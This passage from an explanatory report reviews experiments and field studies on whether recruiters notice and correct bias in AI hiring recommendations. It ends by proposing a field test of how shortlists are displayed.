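Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The balanced AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers ran CVs through three real language models and either copied how often the models favoured White candidates or reversed that preference.

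| AI recommendations | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Both White candidates and no others | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-White candidates and no others | 9% | 14% |

People followed the moderately biased AI closely. It favoured White candidates an average of 74% of the time for high-status jobs and 77% for low-status ones, and people's choices did not differ significantly from those rates. They resisted the severe bias slightly, but their choices still moved a long way towards it.

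The widely quoted figure of 90% is the share of choices in which the favoured group got two of the three interviews, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. Without AI, qualified White and non-White candidates for high-status jobs each had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI recommended both White candidates, that chance rose to about 95% for a qualified White candidate and fell to about 55% for a qualified non-White candidate.

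In the severe condition, participants could see the whole bias on one screen, where the AI had recommended both White candidates and neither of the others. But one screen is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both White ones one time in six. Participants saw the severe bias only once, and at least one of their other two sets of recommendations was balanced.

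Following the AI also seemed harmless. The four candidates were about equally good, so the recommendation worked as a tiebreaker, and no single choice was a mistake. The harm to non-White candidates appears only when the choices are added up. Because the candidates were so close in quality, the experiment can't show whether people would follow a biased AI that recommended clearly worse ones.

Participants weren't looking for bias, since Wilson and colleagues had told them that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and made decisions more efficient. The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed anything unfair, so some may have noticed and gone along with it. Many were also in a hurry or not paying close attention, since participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of all trials, which the researchers excluded. Most had little or no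 hiring experience, though those with more experience did not choose differently.

Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them were still influenced by some biased ones. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes (White candidates for high-status jobs, non-White candidates for low-status ones) changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these participants found the stereotypical bias more obvious. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations when they noticed the bias. Both findings are tentative, because the first comes from an exploratory analysis and people who notice a bias may differ from others in ways that also make them more independent.

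The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and their speed indicates how strongly they associate a racial group with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

Taking the test first made choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was that preference for them for low-status jobs fell by a similar amount. The order of the tasks changed the effect of job status overall (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. The test may simply have reminded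 people about race, which could make them compensate without showing them whether a particular AI was biased.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

In the European Commission's experiment with pairs of applicants, described earlier, participants who used the "generic" AI had almost no need to detect its bias themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues told them that the AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers also showed them a summary of the AI's preferences, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

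| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates on screen | Five, four of them about equally qualified | Two, with different characteristics |
| What the AI showed | Which candidates it recommended | A grade for each characteristic, including gender and nationality, and an overall grade |
| What people knew about the bias | Nothing beyond the recommendations | That the AI used gender and nationality, and which it preferred |
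| Decisions with a biased AI | Two | Twelve |
| Running totals by group | None | None |

Professionals who worked without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made decisions less favourable to Italians. But people didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

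Knowing about the bias therefore did not stop it from affecting decisions. Some professionals may have knowingly followed a biased AI because of money, since most would have earned significantly more by always following it. The generic hiring model was also more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), though the researchers didn't test either on a separate set of applicants.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants described their job as representing their employer's views and did not say they were willing to challenge company guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI. A running total might have shown them how many women they had turned down, but they would still have needed a reason and permission to act on it.

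Bohnet and colleagues found that seeing a male and a female candidate together reduced employers' own gender bias, but their participants had accurate scores and no biased adviser. The newer experiments show that a biased recommendation can still sway people who see the candidates together. Neither of these newer experiments compared showing candidates together with showing them one at a time.

### Changing who is on the list

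An employer could also change the list itself to rely less on reviewers noticing bias. Peng and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, varied the proportions of women and men among the candidates that people ranked for various professions. Balancing the genders corrected the bias in some professions where one gender dominated the pool of candidates, but made no difference in professions where people continued to prefer one gender. The results also depended on the reviewer's gender and the complexity of the task.

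Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) found something similar in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, the experiment mentioned earlier with ranked lists of ten candidates. Algorithms designed to rank the underrepresented gender more fairly generally led people to choose more of its members. How much this helped depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

In both experiments, the researchers measured whom people chose, not whether they recognised a biased list. A balanced list can also make a bias harder to detect. If an employer requires at least two women on every shortlist of five, the gender totals will look reasonable even if the software scores every woman ten points too low. Women who just miss the list would still lose out, and a recruiter who relies on the scores may still reject the women on it. To find that bias, the employer would have to examine the scores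 from before it adjusted the list.

### How many decisions are enough?

A reviewer needs to see more decisions to detect a weaker bias. In Wilson and colleagues' simulations for high-status jobs, real language models favoured White candidates over Black ones 83.5% of the time, and over Hispanic ones 61% of the time. If each shortlist favours one group or the other, and a fair system would favour each half the time, an employer would need about 15 shortlists for an 80% chance of detecting the bias against Black candidates at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 160 for the same chance of detecting the bias against Hispanic candidates.

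A recruiter who fills two vacancies a month would take more than six years to see 160 shortlists and would be unlikely to remember the early ones. An employer with 40 such recruiters would accumulate that many in two months. It makes more sense for the employer to collect the totals centrally than to expect each recruiter to spot the pattern.

Two candidates can be enough to reveal a bias if they differ only in their group, so an employer can submit the same CV twice, once as Daniel and once as Danielle. If the software always gives an unchanged CV the same score, any difference must come from the name. If its scores vary between runs, the employer has to repeat the test and compare averages. Changing the name won't reveal a bias based on other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's network, so the employer has to test those separately.

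For ordinary shortlists, the evidence favours showing reviewers totals for each group. A comparison set of two or five candidates can show that the software ranked a weaker man above a stronger woman, but not whether this happens more often to women than to men. The totals should show the share of each group that the software shortlists for each job, including applicants the recruiter never sees. Reviewers should also be able to see the groups the software hasn't flagged.

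Totals can't identify the individual women who should have ranked higher. Suppose 100 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 20% of them and 30% of equally qualified men. About ten women have probably missed out. To find them, someone has to compare the women just below the cut with the men just above it, and that person needs the authority to change the list.

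## What happens when recruiters review algorithmic shortlists at work?

Recruiters often override an algorithm's recommendations, and field evidence suggests that this helps mainly when they know something the algorithm doesn't. At 15 firms, managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Recruiters on a technology hiring platform chose better candidates when an extra report gave them a reason to pass over people with high CV scores. No published field study seems to have randomly varied whether recruiters saw candidates one at a time, side by side or in groups of similar cases, so these results can't show which format works best.

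### The gender balance at Jobindex

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 15 to 25 suitable people. Since 2023, an algorithm has first offered the recruiter a list of 100 people. The recruiter can check the list and then search for more candidates, or skip it and only search. The results show people's experience, education and skills but hide their names, photographs and gender.

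The researchers used self-reported gender where they had it and otherwise inferred it from first names. They divided the share of available women who reached each stage by the share of available men who did. For example, if a recruiter contacts 0.8% of the women in the database and 1% of the men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to reach that stage.

| Average ratio over 27 months | Recruiter skipped the AI's list | Checked it: people on the list | Checked it: people found by searching afterwards | Checked it: everyone |
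|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed in the results | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Clicked on for details | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The ratio for the algorithm's full lists was 0.64. It would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had contacted the same number of people as the recruiter did, but taken them from the top of each list. Recruiters who only searched reached 0.81, and those who checked the list and then searched reached 0.85. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists.

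The evidence that the combination beats searching alone is weak, because recruiters decided for themselves which lists to check, often according to how hard the job seemed or which industry it was in. The algorithm produced a list for every vacancy, so we can use its lists to see whether the two kinds of vacancy were alike. For vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio on the full lists was 0.66. The published averages imply that it was only about 0.61 where they skipped it. At the top of the lists, the figures were 0.71 and about 0.68. So a gap of 0.03 to 0.05 existed before any recruiter had done anything, and the gap in the people contacted was 0.04. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which is the gap for people found by searching afterwards.)

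A comparison within the checked vacancies is more reliable. Contacting the candidates at the top of the lists would have given a ratio of 0.71, while those recruiters actually contacted from the same lists had a ratio of 0.79. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously. Another possibility is that the algorithm ranked women lower than equally qualified men, so the women on its lists were better qualified than the men, and recruiters noticed. It may have learned this bias from decisions recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs.

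Neither explanation shows that recruiters corrected errors, because the study has no measure of who should have been contacted. The ratios compare women and men in the whole database, whatever their qualifications. Jobindex knows how people responded when a recruiter contacted them, and about 15% responded positively, but it doesn't know whom employers eventually hired. Vacancies with a better gender balance had very slightly more positive responses, so there is no sign that balance reduced candidates' interest.

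The balance also improved over the 27 months for vacancies where recruiters checked the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. But the algorithm's own lists for those vacancies also became more balanced. Jobindex never retrained the algorithm, so a change in the CVs or the vacancies probably explains part of the trend.

### Hiring against a test score

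In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) followed what happened to the people managers hired at 15 firms. The jobs were simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green (the best), yellow or red. Hiring managers had these ratings as well as CVs and interviews. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire anyone they preferred.

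The main outcome was how long workers stayed, which mattered to these firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. When firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every unhired applicant with a better colour. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible for that pool. Suppose a manager has five green applicants, four yellow and one red, and hires one green and one yellow. She has made four exceptions, because she hired the yellow applicant over four greens. The most she could have made is 13, by hiring the red applicant (over five greens and three yellows) and one yellow (over five greens). Her exception rate is 4/13, or 31%. The average in the study was 22%, in pools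 of about 260 applicants.

The researchers compared managers at the same location whose applicant pools were similar in size, share hired and mix of colours, but they did not randomise how much freedom managers had. Workers stayed about 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate. A firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

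Some of these exceptions may not have been real choices. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have made exceptions. But the result also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers passed over one month but hired later. Among these, green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring red applicants was clearer, since passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher output. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers who made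 more exceptions hired more productive workers.

### Why the whole pool was not enough

These managers could compare the ratings of everyone in the pool, though the study doesn't describe how applicants appeared on the screen. Access to better-rated alternatives didn't stop them from making poor exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues explain this with a model in which a manager values each applicant partly for the work they will do and partly for something that doesn't help the firm:

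value to the manager = (1 − k) × value to the firm + k × other appeal

An applicant's other appeal could be a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from an interview, and k is the weight a manager gives it. Managers will make exceptions if they have good private information about applicants or a high k, but only the exceptions based on good information improve hiring. Managers who made more exceptions had worse results, so bias or mistakes must have played a part.

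Comparing applicants can't fix this if the manager compares them on something that barely predicts performance. In the study, green workers stayed an average of 12 days longer than yellow ones. Suppose that tenure has a standard deviation of 100 days among applicants with the same colour, and that interview ratings have a correlation of 0.1 with tenure. If a yellow applicant interviews better than a green one, then:

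expected gain in days from hiring the yellow applicant = 0.1 × 100 × (interview gap in standard deviations) − 12

The exception is worthwhile only if the gap is more than 1.2 standard deviations. A manager who believes the correlation is 0.3 will make an exception whenever the gap is more than 0.4, and her exceptions for gaps between 0.4 and 1.2 will be mistakes on average. Interviewing the two applicants one after the other might help her measure the gap more accurately, but it won't help her judge how much the gap matters. She could learn that from the careers of people she had hired before, but the managers in the study generally did not supervise their hires, so they had little opportunity to do so.

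The jobs were also simple and uniform, so managers had little to add. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or in teams.

### A report with new information

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which recruiters had something to add. It took place at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four authors are affiliated. A total of 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs each completed a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's CV and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The other also saw a report in which the AI rated the applicant's skills, from "not familiar" to "senior".

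The recruiters shortlisted 140 people. Hiring managers, who knew nothing about the experiment, then interviewed them. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

Recruiters with the report chose people whose CV scores averaged 5.6 points lower, but who were about twice as likely to be rated at least mid-level in every skill. Many CV scores were close to the maximum, so they did little to distinguish the best applicants. In a sample of applicants for a similar job, 21% listed a required skill that the AI judged they were "not familiar" with. An outside developer checked 60 of those interviews and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on whether applicants had shown a skill.

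Many of the recruiters' choices look like corrective overrides of the CV score, prompted by a second algorithm. The random split makes this more convincing because it shows how people like those the recruiters passed over performed. The passed-over people with high CV scores never had a final interview, but similar people in the other group did, and they did worse than the people chosen with the report.

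The study has other limitations besides its small sample. Each recruiter stayed in one group, so part of the difference could come from one group having better recruiters. A final interview is also only another judgement, and the researchers don't know how anyone performed in the job. They varied the information recruiters had but not how many candidates appeared together.

A second experiment at micro1 shows how a new screening stage can create omission errors. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of 34,493 applicants for a junior web development job to a process that began with the AI interview. About three quarters of them (19,133) never completed the interview. Recruiters were free to shortlist these applicants but did not consider them, although their CV scores were only 1.4 points lower on average. Dropping out also had little to do with how well they would probably have done in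 the interview.

Of the 35 people shortlisted through this process, 54% passed the final interview, compared with 34% of the 35 shortlisted in the usual way. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Even if it is real, it doesn't measure how many good applicants the recruiters ignored.

### Ratings with and without an AI score

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested how seeing an AI's score affects people's ratings of job applicants. They advertised a real web development job and paid about 500 people in the technology industry, most of whom had hiring experience, to rate the applicants from 0 to 100. Each evaluator rated two women and two men, using each applicant's interview answers and a short profile. The researchers told evaluators that their ratings would help decide who was hired.

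Some evaluators saw applicants' first names, others saw names and the AI's scores, and a third group saw neither. Evaluators who saw only names gave men an average score of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared in the group that saw neither, which suggests that knowing an applicant's gender had caused it. When evaluators saw both names and AI scores, men averaged only about one point higher, a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI scored women and men about equally.

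The AI scores reduced the gender gap in some comparisons, but the results don't show that they removed the bias. Avery and colleagues compared the gap with and without AI scores. The difference was not significant for the average rating (p = 0.22), but it was significant near the top of the scale (p = 0.02), where an employer would look for people to hire. Among evaluators who believed that men were generally better at web development, the scores reduced the gap from 5.6 points to 0.6.

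The scores had a much larger effect on how high the ratings were. The AI gave applicants an average of only 31, and evaluators who saw its scores gave an average of 56, compared with 73 among those who didn't. They weren't copying the AI, since only 8% of their ratings were within five points of its scores. If an employer interviewed everyone rated at least 64, it would interview about three quarters of the applicants if evaluators had no AI scores, and fewer than half if they did.

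The experiment did not measure how well the applicants would do the job, so a lower rating might be a correction or a sign of over-reliance on a harsh algorithm. The researchers randomised the information in the profiles but did not compare different ways of arranging them.

### What would the rejected applicants have done?

All these studies face the problem that employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have performed. This can make good overrides look bad. Suppose a company needs 20 payroll clerks, and its software recommends 20 people. The recruiter hires 15 of them and replaces the other five with lower-ranked applicants. A year later, 12 of the 15 are doing well (80%), but only three of the five replacements are (60%).

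The company can't tell from its records whether she should have followed the software. The replacements took the places of the five people she rejected, not of the 15 she hired, so the effect of her overrides depends on how those five would have done. If only one of them would have done well, her overrides gained the company two good clerks, but if four would have, they lost it one.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. Hoffman and colleagues used applicants whom managers hired later, but they might differ from those who were never hired. The researchers who studied bail relied on the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. An employer could do something similar by assigning vacancies to recruiters at random.

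Another approach is to follow applicants' careers elsewhere. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same 1,019 interviews, then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior the job was. This method covers applicants regardless of the original employer's decision, but finding work partly reflects what other employers like. Most of the largest American companies use the same tool, so its scores might predict who gets a job partly because employers use them to decide whom to hire.

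An employer could get a more direct answer by having a computer choose at random whenever the recruiter and the software prefer different people for the last interview place. An interviewer who didn't know who had preferred whom would then assess the person chosen. If 60% of the recruiter's choices and 40% of the software's would pass, the employer would need about 190 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Interviewing both people each time would be more informative, but it would double the number of interviews.

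### Trials under way

A seminar abstract from the Luxembourg research institute LISER (2026) describes a project with Restworld, an Italian platform that matches people with hospitality jobs. Restworld's human reviewers were less likely to shortlist migrants than natives with similar experience, and this gap varied widely between reviewers. When Restworld introduced AI, interview and hiring rates rose for both groups, but the AI also produced much longer shortlists, which may explain much of the increase.

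The January 2026 abstract describes experiments in progress that randomise whether employers can see the algorithm's recommendations. A search in December 2026 found no published results. These experiments should show whether seeing a recommendation changes employers' decisions, but not whether a different display would help employers notice more errors.

Other planned trials also focus on who or what does the shortlisting. FAIRWORK, a project listed in the European Union's CORDIS research database, will compare algorithms with human reviewers on a hospitality platform. A French trial, described in *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* from the research network J-PAL, randomises whether public employment advisers get AI suggestions when they shortlist people for employers.

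A pilot in Mexico comes closer to testing the effect of presentation. According to J-PAL's *Combining AI and Human Judgement to Improve Labor Market Matching*, a random subset of hiring managers will get reports that compare each applicant with similar and dissimilar current employees. The idea is that managers may know better than the algorithm what their location needs, since an airport café may need a different kind of barista from a café in a village. Because the reports also add information, even a clear benefit would not show that the format was responsible.

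### A field test of format

A service like Jobindex would be a good place to test presentation format, because its recruiters complete more than 2,000 vacancies a month. For each vacancy, the software could randomly show its recommended candidates either one at a time or in sets of four, and keep everything else the same.

Some recruiters would skip the recommendations, as recruiters did for 37% of vacancies in the Jobindex study. The researchers would still have to count those vacancies under the display the software had chosen. Otherwise, a tedious display would look better than it was if recruiters skipped it for the hardest jobs.

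Randomising the format by vacancy lets researchers compare each recruiter with herself, but what she learns from one display may affect how she uses the other. Giving each recruiter only one display avoids this but requires more people. The earlier figure of about 385 judgements of wrong recommendations per format applies if the judgements are independent. If each recruiter judges 20 errors and her judgements have a correlation of 0.1, each format needs about 1,120 judgements, or 56 recruiters.

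The errors must be identified without relying on the recruiter's opinion. The easiest to identify are those anyone can check against the job advert. For example, if a job requires an electrician's licence, it is a misordering error to rank an unlicensed candidate above an equally experienced licensed one. Two specialists could mark such errors in advance, without seeing the ranking's scores or the recruiter's decisions. They should also read a random sample of the CVs that didn't make the list, to estimate how many good candidates the software left out.

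If researchers plant extra errors, a colleague should correct any that the recruiter misses before the service contacts anyone, so that the experiment doesn't keep a real applicant from getting a job.

Blind interviews with some of the chosen and rejected candidates would show whether catching errors leads to better shortlists. They would be hard to use as the main measure, because changing the display would probably affect interview results less than the new information did in the micro1 trial. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 interviews per format, even if the results were independent.

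Researchers can hold reviewing time constant in a laboratory, but recruiters at work decide when to stop. A field test should therefore record how long they spend reviewing and report errors caught per hour as well as per vacancy. It should also run for several months, since recruiters may look more carefully at any display while it is new.
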